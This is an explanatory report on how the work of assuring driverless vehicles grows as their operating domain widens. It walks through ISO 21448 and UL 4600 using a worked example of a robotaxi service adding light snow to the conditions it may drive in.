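# How the work of assuring self-driving vehicles grows as their operating domain widens

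## What a driving system is approved for, and what its assurance costs

A self-driving vehicle is a car or truck driven by a computer. Regulators and engineers call the equipment that does the driving an automated driving system. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rulebook, defines it as the hardware and software that together can carry out the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

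Engineers design each self-driving system now in service only for certain roads, speeds, weather, hours and traffic. These conditions are its operational design domain, or ODD. A company with a working service in one city will usually want to add a second city, freeways or snow, and each time someone has to show that the vehicle is safe under the new conditions. It is hard to say how much work this takes, or whether it depends mainly on the width of the ODD, because the companies that know publish almost nothing about it.

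The question matters most for driverless operation, in which a vehicle drives on public roads with no human on board ready to take over. California issues separate permits for testing with and without a driver in the seat. The California DMV also recognises remote assistants, who can advise a driverless vehicle or give it a new goal, and remote drivers, who can steer and brake it. But without a safety driver, nobody on board can correct a mistake in the second or two available, so much of the assurance the driver used to provide has to come from evidence gathered beforehand.

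### Describing the conditions

The California DMV defines an ODD as the operating conditions a system is designed for, including environmental and time-of-day restrictions and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". The department finalised its current rules on April 28, 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The older definition, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, explicitly listed geographic area, roadway type and speed range.

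The standard ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets out how to write down an ODD, which neither wording does. It sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in place: zones, junctions, tunnels and bridges, roadworks, and the road itself, from motorways down to parking spaces. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. BSI, the British standards body, published its own taxonomy in 2020, which fed into the international one. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), known as PAS 1883:2025, is now a guide to applying ISO 34503. It adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. BSI also supplies detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain that vary over space and time.

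Two rules in the ISO standard affect how much assurance work a system needs. A developer who includes a broad attribute in an ODD also includes everything under it, so "rain" without a limit means all rain, and a system that can handle only light rain needs an explicit limit (ISO's example is 2.5 mm an hour). Similarly, a developer who names a zone includes everything inside it except what the definition explicitly excludes, so adding a city to an ODD is a large claim.

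The written ODD will also leave out some real driving conditions. ISO distinguishes it from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which the vehicle will have to work, and acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition covers every attribute or occurrence in that domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe the same problem in AI systems generally. They argue that experts can often state the range of one parameter, but that the relationships between parameters can be almost impossible to define in advance, for instance when they depend on the weather. Counting the attributes in an ODD therefore gives only a rough measure of its breadth.

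### Widening along separate axes

An ODD can grow in some respects and stay fixed in others. In September 2021 the California DMV (2021) let Cruise, a robotaxi company, run a commercial service on surface streets in designated parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in nothing worse than light rain and light fog. In December 2022 Cruise asked a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), for permission to carry paying passengers without a safety driver across the whole city, at any hour, at up to 35 miles per hour. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) granted the request in August 2023. The permitted area, hours and speed had widened, but the permitted weather had not. *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists heavy fog, sleet, rain and smoke as still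 off limits.

The axes are defined separately, but a change on one can also bring a change on another. Aurora, which runs driverless freight trucks in the southern United States, could add darkness as a separate step. Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025) announced night driving between Dallas and Houston, a route its trucks already drove by day. On a later route, the new area also brought new weather. According to Trucking Dive, Aurora had to validate its system against fast-moving dust storms before it could open that route.

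Interactions between an ODD's attributes can greatly increase the number of cases to check. Suppose an ODD has five attributes, one of them weather, and an engineer divides each into three settings. If the attributes do not interact, there are 15 settings to check, and a fourth kind of weather makes 16. If every combination can behave differently, there are 3⁵ = 243 cases, and the fourth kind of weather adds 81 more. Real systems fall somewhere between. Some attributes need to be tested together, as in ISO's example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain, but many combinations never occur or make no difference. Much of the disagreement about how much work a wider ODD adds is about how many of those 81 cases need their own evidence.

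### Why the evidence comes mostly from behaviour

In conventional software, an engineer writes a rule, and a reviewer can read it and trace it back to a requirement. A learned driver's responses come instead from numerical parameters that training has adjusted to fit data, so there is no such rule to read. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models can contain up to trillions of interacting parameters, too many for a person to follow without some simplifying proxy. It also notes that a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the code multiplies its matrices correctly without knowing whether the car will stop for a child.

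Inspection still has a role because the safety case, the structured argument for safety that California now requires, covers vehicle integration, maintenance and remote operations as well as the driving itself. But to assess driving decisions, engineers have to watch what the system does on the road, on a track or in simulation. A good result is evidence about the conditions tested, and how far it applies to other conditions has to be justified separately. The amount of assurance work therefore depends on the ODD.

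Nolte and colleagues argue that the open world is a source of uncertainty separate from machine learning, and would cause problems even for a driving system made entirely of hand-written rules. In their hypothetical example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two vehicles in a parked row. If the designers never specified that parked vehicles create hidden areas, the car may pass too fast to stop, even though no component has failed. Any kind of software could have this gap in its specification, but fixing it in a learned system means adding labelled examples of hidden areas to the training data. If Nolte and colleagues are right, some of the extra work of assuring a wider ODD would remain even if researchers could fully interpret neural networks.

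ISO describes how to turn an ODD into tests. The developer first derives scenarios from the ODD, then picks behaviours from a library, including undesirable ones, and combines the two with scripted actions by other road users. The tests should cover conditions inside the ODD, at its boundary and beyond it, where the system should either not engage or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Finally, the developer compares the full set of tests with the ODD definition to find any gaps. A wider ODD produces more scenarios at the first step and has a longer boundary to test.

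In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) criticise the expectation that developers can establish safety by scaling up testing after the design is finished. They want engineers to build the safety argument alongside the vehicle and keep revising it once the vehicle is in service. A count of tests therefore leaves out part of the work of assurance.

### What counts as effort

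Assurance effort is the work of producing and maintaining evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Companies do not publish how much of this work they do, so anyone studying it has to use indirect measures, all of which are incomplete.

Miles are the most common measure of assurance work. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that under the state's new rules, a light vehicle must log 50,000 test miles before its maker can move to the next permit stage, and a heavy truck must log 500,000. A mile on an empty freeway at noon counts the same as a mile downtown in fog, and the count leaves out simulation, where much of the work happens.

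Test counts do include simulation. Aurora (2026) ran more than four million tests before clearing the software release that opened its route to Phoenix. But it did not say how many were new and how many were automatic reruns of old tests, which may take almost no work.

Calendar time is easy to observe but hard to interpret, because it includes time spent waiting for the regulator as well as the company's own work. Cruise waited almost eight months for its wider San Francisco permit, from December 16, 2022 to August 10, 2023. The CPUC spent part of that period collecting protests and comments, and extended the deadline for them to February. The time between one city and the next is also hard to interpret, because it depends on depots, hiring and demand too.

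Staffing and spending are the most direct measures of assurance effort, but they are also the figures companies are least likely to break down, and the line between assurance and other work is blurry. For example, Aurora reports that it can now map a new route after a single manual drive, with little or no human help. That makes a new route cheaper, but mapping is mostly preparation for driving, so we can infer little from the saving about the cost of showing that the driving is safe.

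### Breadth is not fleet size

A service that enters more cities normally also buys more vehicles and drives more miles, and headlines tend to call all of this "expansion". Estimating the cost of assurance requires separating fleet growth from a wider ODD, because they add different kinds of work. Putting more vehicles on the same roads leaves the ODD unchanged, but it brings more chances to meet a rare event, more incidents to investigate and a need for more remote staff. If the service adds new kinds of road, it has new claims to support, even if it runs only five vehicles.

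Aurora's record in 2026 is an unusually clear example of operating domain and fleet size changing separately. In February the company tripled its driverless network to ten routes and added rain, fog and heavy wind to the permitted weather. Bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time the year before. Yet Aurora had been running only ten trucks in December, and Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* reports that it then cut the fleet, partly to free capacity for validating new routes. AutoTechInsight's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks for 10 US Sun Belt routes* describes a later plan to put new trucks on the same ten routes, which would enlarge the fleet without adding routes. That plan does not completely isolate fleet growth, because the new hardware needs its own assurance work.

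Permits can mislead in the same way. Approved scope is what a permit allows, and operated scope is what the company does on a given day. In November 2025, the California DMV approved the robotaxi company Waymo to operate across the whole Bay Area and east to Sacramento, but nobody could yet order a ride from San Francisco to the other side of the bay (Campbell, 2025, *DMV greenlights Waymo driverless taxis to expand services across Bay Area*). Measuring breadth from the permit map alone would have included several counties where Waymo did not yet offer driverless service.

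### Five rival answers

At least five factors could determine the cost of assurance, and they lead to different predictions about a company that already serves one city and adds another.

- The size of the learned model. The case for this rests on opacity: more parameters mean more behaviour that nobody can read off in advance. A company that takes the same network to a new city should then pay almost nothing extra. The bill should arrive when it swaps in a larger network, even if the service area stays put.
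- The number of driving behaviours, such as merging, turning across traffic or yielding to someone on foot. A new city should cost as much as the new manoeuvres it demands. One with familiar junctions would be nearly free, and one with trams and roundabouts might not be.
- The breadth of the ODD. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) supplies the premise, that ODD definitions set the limits of safety cases and testing. A new city should cost something even when the network and the manoeuvres are the same, because the same left turn has to work with other road markings, light, rain and local habits. The cost should rise with the difference between the cities.
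- The frequency of software changes. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) calls for validation reviews and impact analyses when safety documents such as the ODD change, and the same logic extends naturally to the software. A new city should then cost about as much as one more release, and a release that adds no city should cost about the same.
- The strictness of the safety target. Nolte and colleagues use, for their example, a risk below that of human drivers in comparable ODDs. A tighter target raises the cost in old and new cities alike. Under a fixed target, a second city should be cheap if the company may pool its record across both, and expensive if it has to meet the target in each.

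More than one of these can be true, and the effects of some may multiply. If a company has to recheck every release in every city, four releases a year mean four rounds of checking for a service in one city and forty for a service in ten. The amount of work would then depend on both breadth and frequency, and neither alone would explain it.

They also tend to change together, which makes the public record hard to interpret. Aurora's first four driverless releases added, in order, the Dallas to Houston route, night driving, El Paso, and then longer routes and worse weather. Every release came with a wider ODD, so counting releases gives the same series as counting ODD extensions. The informative cases are those where only one thing changes: a new city with the same software, a new neural network on the same streets, or a stricter target with the same software and streets.

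## ISO 21448: finding the conditions that trigger failures

If a wider ODD means more assurance work, the extra work should show up in the procedure engineers follow when they add a condition. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, sets out such a procedure for both driver assistance and full automation. German approval rules for driverless vehicles accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). Following one new condition through the procedure measures the effort in repeated steps, tests and hours of expert time, though not in money.

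### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the older standard, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software, on the assumption that a car working as specified is safe. That assumption is poor for a car that has to interpret its surroundings, because such a car can misread the road even when every component works as designed. ISO (2022) uses the term SOTIF, safety of the intended functionality, for the absence of unreasonable risk from errors of this kind. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) offers a rough analogy in which SOTIF concerns the safety of the driver and ISO 26262 that of the vehicle's more traditional electronics.

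The risk comes from functional insufficiencies, which are either errors or gaps in the specification, such as a missing uncommon road sign, or limits of the technology, such as a sensor's range. Either can be harmless for years until a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

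Widening the ODD can therefore cause new failures even if the developer doesn't change the software, because the vehicle may meet conditions that trigger its existing insufficiencies. This is the most direct reason to expect a wider ODD to take more work to assure.

ISO sorts the scenarios inside an ODD into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, summarise as follows:

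| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Discovering a dangerous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and fixing the problem moves it to Area 1. A growing list of known problems can therefore be a sign of progress, but its length is little guide to how much remains in Area 3. Widening the ODD adds scenarios to all four areas.

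### Adding light snow, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi company serves a city in clear weather at up to 30 mph and wants to keep running in light snow. The streets, the manoeuvres and the neural network stay the same at first.

The company's first new task is to rewrite the specification. The new version needs a numerical limit for "light" snow, because "snow" alone would include a blizzard. The limit has to cover snow on the road as well as snow in the air, because an hour of light flakes can leave a frozen street slippery. The company must also decide what the car does if the snowfall passes the limit during a trip.

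Much of the hazard analysis carries over to a wider ODD. Engineers list hazardous vehicle-level behaviours, such as braking too late, braking for no reason or drifting out of the lane. ISO does not confine this analysis to the ODD, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), so a careful clear-weather analysis should already contain these behaviours. But their ratings can change. A developer may set a behaviour aside if people can generally control its effects or if it causes no harm. On a dry road, the driver behind can usually cope with mild, needless braking. On snow, that driver may slide into the robotaxi, so the behaviour goes back into the analysis.

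The company then sets acceptance criteria, which define how much risk may remain. ISO lists several rationales for them, including doing at least as well as a comparable existing system and preventing more harm than the system causes. The same rationale can lead to a different number in snow. In ISO's worked example for emergency braking, the benchmark is the total distance people drive divided by their number of rear-end collisions. A benchmark for snow needs both figures for snowy roads, which a national mileage total does not provide. The company must also choose whether to compare its cars with people driving in snow or with people driving in general. If people crash more often in snow, the comparison with snow driving is easier to pass, but passengers then face more risk than in clear weather.

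Most of the new analysis comes at the next step, the search for functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. Three candidates are obvious:

- Snow covers the lane markings. A car that uses them to keep its position may drift, or may follow the tyre tracks of other vehicles into the wrong place.
- Flakes reflect the pulses of the lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance. The car may brake for an obstacle that isn't there, or may pick out a real one later than it would in clear air.
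- The road is slippery, so braking takes longer.

The third is easy to quantify. Ignoring reaction time, a car needs a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. From 30 mph (13.4 m/s), that is about 13 m with a coefficient of 0.7, which is reasonable for a dry road, and about 46 m with 0.2, which is plausible for snow. If the planning software still assumed a dry road and started braking 13 m before a pedestrian, the car would reach the pedestrian at about 25 mph. This would not be a malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262, because the brakes and software would have followed their specification, which was wrong for snow.

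These conditions also interact. Suppose the lidar detects a pedestrian at 60 m in clear air but only at 40 m in falling snow. The car can stop in time on a dry road in snowfall, or on a slippery road in clear air. But when snow is falling and the road is slippery, the car needs 46 m to stop and has only 40 m. Engineers who tested each condition separately would miss this failure.

The company can respond by changing the system or by restricting its use. ISO 21448 also allows for handing control to a person, but that is little help in a car with nobody at the wheel. A restriction can take little work. At 16 mph the car stops in 13 m even at a friction coefficient of 0.2, so a speed cap in snow restores the old braking distance. A change to the system can require repeating earlier tests. For example, a filter that discards isolated lidar returns would remove snowflakes, but it might also remove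 a thin pole or a wire, even in clear weather, so the company would have to repeat some of its clear-weather tests.

The company next tests known scenarios, first on the sensors, planner and brakes separately and then on the whole vehicle. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a thesis written with Volkswagen, Zhu (2025) recommends adding the difficult condition, such as snow, to ordinary scenarios that the car has already passed. This lets the company reuse its catalogue of scenarios, but it must still test every snowy version.

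To search for unknown scenarios, ISO recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet testing. Clear-weather miles contribute little to the search for scenarios involving snow, and a city may get only a few days of light snow in a winter. A company could therefore spend most of the testing period waiting for snow, and its total mileage would be a poor measure of how much of the search it has done. How many snowy miles would be enough is a separate statistical question.

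After the release decision, ISO 21448 requires the company to monitor the system in service, partly to check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was right. Monitoring can also reveal triggering conditions that the analysis missed. For robotaxis, these have included floods and freeway closures.

Every step therefore needs at least a review. The hazard list and the acceptance rationale mostly still apply, but the triggering conditions, the tests and the search for unknowns need new evidence. How much of the clear-weather evidence remains valid depends on whether the software changes. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* warns that after a change to most modules, a developer who relies on whole-vehicle road testing must in principle restart that testing from scratch. It proposes analysing the components and the ODD separately, so that the developer can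 reuse whichever analysis has not changed.

A software release can also reopen the search for triggering conditions even if the ODD stays the same. Zhu gives the example of a car that gets traffic sign information from its map. Stickers on signs do not affect it until a new release adds sign recognition by camera, and then they need testing. Zhu also reports that in industrial projects a software fix can be very quick, but checking the whole system afterwards takes much longer.

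### How the combinations multiply

The pedestrian example shows why engineers test conditions in combination. Seven factors, such as weather, light, road surface, road type, speed, other road users and manoeuvre, with four values each, give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. If adding snow requires an eighth factor for how much of the lane markings it hides (none, some, most or all), the total rises to 4⁸ = 65,536. If the company instead records snow as a fifth kind of weather, the total is 5 × 4⁶ = 20,480. The snow is the same in both cases, so the number of combinations depends partly on how the company chose to describe the ODD.

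Not all of these need a test. Zhu crossed 12 difficult conditions, two of them involving snow, with 16 driving scenarios and checked all 192 pairs against a set of rules. Only 94 were compatible. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes another way to prioritise, which is to cross ODD parameters with 21 driving behaviours and profile which parameters stress each behaviour most. For example, snow might matter a great deal for an unprotected turn but very little for waiting at a red light.

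Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests much more. The test set must include every pair of values at least once, but not every full combination. (ISO's bibliography lists a report on combinatorial testing by NIST, the US standards institute.) Seven factors with four values each form 21 pairs of factors, and each of those has 16 pairs of values, for a total of 336. One test covers 21 of these, so at least 16 tests are needed. With eight factors there are 448 pairs and each test covers 28, so the lower bound is still 16. Practical test sets are somewhat larger, typically two or three dozen tests in either case, so the eighth factor adds only a few tests even though it quadruples the number of combinations.

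Adding snow as a fifth kind of weather requires even fewer extra tests. It creates 4,096 new combinations, but four tests are enough to pair snow with every value of the other six factors. Few people would accept four tests as evidence that a car can drive in snow, so the assumptions behind pairwise coverage matter.

Pairwise testing assumes, first, that any failure depends on at most two of the listed factors. A failure caused by the slippery road and the late lidar detection fits that assumption. But if the failure also required the pedestrian to be wearing dark clothes at night, a pairwise set could easily miss it. Any three factors have 64 combinations of values, so a set of 24 tests can cover at most 24 of them. Covering every combination of three factors takes at least 64 tests. Nobody has shown how many factors a typical driving failure involves.

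Pairwise coverage also treats each value as if one test could represent it, but Zhu's simulations show that outcomes can differ greatly within a single value. Zhu ran the driving software Apollo with perfect information about its surroundings while an oncoming car pulled into its lane to overtake a stopped vehicle. When the oncoming car drove at 9 m/s, Apollo stopped 16.3 m short of it. At 11.1 m/s, the gap was 5.6 m. When the oncoming car started 20 m further away at the same speed of 11.1 m/s, the two collided because Apollo recognised the lane change too late. A pairwise table would count all three runs as "oncoming car overtakes", and a test set might include any one of them.

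People supply the factors. Patel and colleagues describe a combinatorial method for generating scenarios, and its results depend on expert knowledge and discretionary choices of parameters. If nobody lists snow on the sensor housing as a factor, no test set built from the list will cover it, however many values it combines. So although pairwise testing can search known factors with few tests, it provides no evidence about unknown ones.

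How fast assurance effort grows with the ODD depends on how many conditions have to coincide before a car fails, which has to be determined empirically and may differ between systems. The number of tests grows exponentially if they must cover every combination of conditions, but hardly at all if covering every pair is enough. The total effort also depends on how much work each test takes. A simulated run takes little work if the simulator reproduces lidar returns from snow well enough, but someone has to establish that it does, probably by driving in real snow.

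### Finding triggering conditions

All of this depends on a good list of triggering conditions, and several researchers think the standard gives too little help in making one. In *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a thesis with a co-supervisor at Mercedes-Benz, Wan (2025) states that no mature method exists for identifying these conditions systematically.

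ISO demonstrates two kinds of analysis adapted from the study of component failures. One works backwards from a hazard to its causes, and the other works forwards from an insufficiency to its effects. Zhu argues that both help engineers record how a known triggering condition leads to harm, but that neither helps them find the condition. ISO recommends a third method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for finding triggering conditions. Engineers use it to look for unsafe commands within the system, such as a missing order to slow down. Zhu objects that countless scenarios could lead to that missing order, and that experts using the method are left to brainstorm a few of them.

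Zhu's alternative is to break a recorded driving scenario into phases. Experts list how the car could perform each manoeuvre wrongly, then use a grid of scenario elements and system components to check whether each element could make each component fail. In four workshops, 16 developers and test engineers identified 122 difficult conditions from ten scenarios filmed in Hamburg and one session without a scenario. Each workshop was scheduled for 2.5 hours, so this took about 40 hours of expert time, or about 20 minutes per condition.

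That is one of the few published figures for assurance effort in staff time, and it suggests that the first pass takes little of it. But it excludes preparation and the far larger job of testing 122 conditions. It is unclear how much the structure helped. In the last workshop, the experts listed 20 conditions by working through a scenario and 43 without one, in a session planned to last 20 minutes. One participant found it hard to tell when a scenario was "done", and Zhu accepts that no one can prove such a list complete. Zhu suggests judging whether the search is sufficient partly by how much of the ODD the analysed scenarios cover. By that criterion, a wider ODD needs more scenarios and more sessions.

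Automation may reduce the time experts spend on this work. Wan's tool stores scenarios, insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres in a structured database and generates triggering conditions from it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a framework that uses AI to generate layouts for a simulator and flags an Area 3 scenario whenever the navigation software breaks a safety limit. This can find combinations nobody thought of, but only those the simulator can represent. The framework represents the world as a discrete grid, which suits blocked views, clutter and narrow passages. Simulating lidar returns from snowflakes would also require a detailed model of the sensor.

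### Setting a number

After listing the conditions, the company has to decide how much evidence is enough. ISO calls this amount a validation target, for example a number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* points out that the quantitative methods appear only in Annex C, which is informative and so imposes no requirements.

The Annex C example starts from a tolerable rate of harm, $A_H$, and works back to a tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour, $R_{HB}$:

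$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P(E \mid HB)\cdot P(C \mid E)\cdot P(S \mid C)}$$

The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone, that nobody can then control the situation, and that the resulting harm is severe enough to count. The company then has to drive a distance of $-\ln(\alpha)/R_{HB}$ without seeing the behaviour, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that an unsafe system passes by luck.

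Snow can raise this target, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the company tolerates one injury per 10 million km, and one late braking in ten causes an injury on dry roads. It can tolerate one late braking per million km, and at $\alpha$ = 5% it must drive 3 million km without any. If half of all late brakings on snow cause an injury, the tolerable rate falls to one per 5 million km and the target rises to 15 million km. In the version of the test that Betschinske and colleagues analyse, the company fails if one late braking occurs before the end. It can't simply extend the drive, and may have to modify the system and start again.

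Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), examined how ISO 21448 handles such numbers and found problems at several levels. The most basic is that its definitions are circular. The standard defines a triggering condition in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines, and its diagrams explain hazardous behaviour in terms of triggering conditions. Putze and colleagues propose building the definitions up from harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and the other terms follow from these.

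ISO 21448's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy do not require a developer to quantify risk, although its examples of acceptance criteria are all quantitative. When developers screen hazards, the standard has them treat severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions and leave out exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, says the standard gives no general reason why this simplification should be sufficient. Exposure is one of the main things that changes when a company extends its operating domain to include snow.

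DLR researchers identify three faults in the Annex C formula. First, its probabilities leave out conditions they depend on, since the severity of a crash depends on the behaviour that led to it as well as on the loss of control. Second, it allows for only one way that each harm can arise. Third, it assumes that field data can supply the probabilities for any system, although a car's own choice of route affects what it meets. Their example for the last two faults is a truck with plates of ice on its roof. A car may follow too closely because it does not recognise the ice, or it may swerve badly when the ice falls. Either can end with ice hitting the car, so the formula should add the probabilities of both. A car that prefers highways will also probably follow more trucks.

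Their proposed replacement adds up every known combination of triggering condition $T$, hazardous behaviour $B$ and hazardous event $E$ that can lead to a harm $H$:

$$P(H) \le \sum_{E,B,T} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T)$$

This describes the effect of widening an ODD much better. Covered markings, lidar returns and slippery roads each add terms, and each term needs its own evidence or a reason why old evidence still applies. But the inequality holds only if the harm never occurs by a route missing from the list, so Area 3 must contain nothing relevant, which the company can't show. Putze and colleagues also leave most of the estimation of the probabilities to future research. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023), from the same institute, outlines one way to estimate the causal effect of a triggering condition from simulated driving.

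Other proposals try to reduce the distance a company has to drive. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten of them and found that all had gaps or other serious shortcomings and none could fully replace road testing. Two are especially relevant to snow. The first splits the rate of a hazardous behaviour into how often its trigger occurs and how likely the behaviour is when it does. The company could estimate from fleet logs how often snow hides the markings, then stage that situation hundreds of times on a test track. This could save a lot of driving, provided the staged cases resemble the real ones.

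The other proposal relies on redundancy. If the camera and the lidar fail independently, they will rarely fail together, so the company can set a less strict target for each. But snow can hide the markings from the camera and clutter the lidar data at the same time. An independence argument that was sound in clear weather may not hold in snow, and the company would then have to replace evidence it had counted on.

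On October 14, 2025, ISO started a project to revise the standard. Its page for the second edition, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists the project as newly registered, with the same scope as the 2022 edition. It is not yet public whether the new edition will adopt any of the DLR repairs, so a company adding snow to its operating domain today still works from the 2022 text.

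## UL 4600: which parts of a safety case carry over to a wider domain

After the ISO 21448 procedure, the robotaxi company that wants to drive in light snow has some new test results and many more old ones from clear weather. Its engineers then have to decide which of the old results still apply. They do this in the safety case, and UL 4600 is a standard for judging whether a driverless vehicle's safety case is good enough. The number of claims that need rechecking after a change is a convenient but crude measure of effort, because one claim may take an afternoon to recheck and another a whole winter.

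### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough to test. Koopman (2021), the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, gives the example of a claim that the car avoids pedestrians. The argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them. This produces three sub-claims: the car detects pedestrians, it manoeuvres around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't. Tests, analyses and simulations support each sub-claim.

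Laying the argument out like this shows which claims a change affects. If falling snow shortens the lidar's range, the old evidence for detection no longer applies, so the claim about avoiding pedestrians loses its support too, even if the steering software hasn't changed.

Every claim also holds only for a stated setting. Aurora (2025) defines a safety case as an argument about a particular use of a system in a particular operating environment. A wider ODD therefore changes the top claim, and the developer can't assume that the old argument supports the new one.

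Some arguments in a safety case depend on the operating domain much more than others. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) divides a safety case into arguments about the product, the development process, compliance with laws and standards, the context, and the soundness of the reasoning. Adding snow to the domain affects most of the product argument, which covers how the car drives. The process argument covers matters such as the company's safety culture and may not involve the weather at all. The context argument describes the vehicle and where it operates, so the company has to rewrite it first.

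### What UL 4600 requires

The third and current edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is 291 pages long and applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. This edition added driverless trucks to the standard's scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

The developer must define the ODD and argue that the vehicle remains acceptably safe if it leaves that domain, for instance when a storm arrives mid-trip. The case must include a log of hazards and show how the developer has dealt with them. If the vehicle uses machine learning, the case must cover the training data and any later changes to the learned behaviour. The developer also needs an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which show whether the claims still hold once the vehicle is in service.

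Much of UL 4600 consists of prompts, which are lists of things a developer might overlook. *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, in Mobility Engineering Technology, quotes Koopman as saying that developers "only have to do the stuff that matters". The prompts are not exhaustive, and UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

UL 4600 sets no number of test miles. When Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced the first edition, it said the standard contained no pass/fail criteria and did not cover road testing or acceptable levels of risk. The standard therefore does not fix how much evidence a wider ODD requires. The developer proposes an amount and has to persuade an assessor that it is enough. Two companies could extend their ODDs to include the same light snow after very different amounts of testing, and both could conform.

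Loba, Salem and colleagues point out that UL 4600 also gives criteria for judging a safety case but no process for building one. Nat Beuse, who helped write the standard while head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering Technology, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) therefore pairs UL 4600 with a complementary framework, ISO 5083, which covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems.

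### Adding light snow to a small safety case

According to UL (2023), the standard covers changes during a vehicle's life that may affect its ODD. After such a change, the developer has to argue that the risk is still acceptable. To do that, engineers have to find every part of the safety case that depends on the old ODD. They need to review the hazard log, every claim that assumes something about the weather, the conditions in which they gathered each piece of evidence, and the thresholds of the indicators. The table shows this review for nine claims from an invented safety case for the robotaxi company.

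| Claim | After adding light snow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If one power supply fails, a second keeps the steering and brakes working | Stands | The backup does not depend on visibility or grip |
| Outsiders cannot take control of the car through its data link | Stands | Snow does not affect access to the software |
| The company investigates every crash and corrects the cause | Stands | The procedure is the same in any weather |
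| The car detects pedestrians early enough to stop | Needs new evidence | Snow shortens detection range and lengthens braking |
| The car stays in its lane | Needs new evidence | Snow can cover the markings |
| The car stops within the distance the planner assumes | Needs new evidence | The road has less grip |
| Remote assistants can understand the scene from the cameras | Needs new evidence | Flakes and dirty lenses obscure the picture |
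| The car operates only in clear weather | Needs rewriting | It is no longer true |
| The car ends its trip safely when snow begins | Needs rewriting | The car must now respond to a limit on snowfall |

Four of the nine claims need new evidence, and they probably account for nearly all the work. The other five still need to be checked. For example, the claim about the backup power supply carries over to a domain with snow only if the original evidence covered freezing temperatures, because cold weakens batteries.

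The company may also need claims that have no counterpart in the old case. For example, it may have to argue that the car can keep snow off its sensor covers, which a clear-weather case doesn't need to address. The life cycle that Loba and colleagues proposed in 2026 includes an operation for adding such claims, called extension, as well as operations for removing irrelevant parts and filling in a template. They also warn against collecting evidence before writing the argument, because engineers then tend to build the argument around the evidence they already have. A company with years of clear-weather results could easily make this mistake.

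Widening the ODD can make the claim about ending the trip harder to satisfy. Loba and colleagues examine a similar claim for a truck that may not drive in heavy snow. The truck must classify the snowfall and the type of road correctly, recognise that it has left its ODD, and then manoeuvre to a safe state. Their starting template had omitted the manoeuvre, so they added it. A robotaxi that may not drive in any snow only has to detect snow. Once light snow is allowed, it has to judge how heavy the snow is, which is harder.

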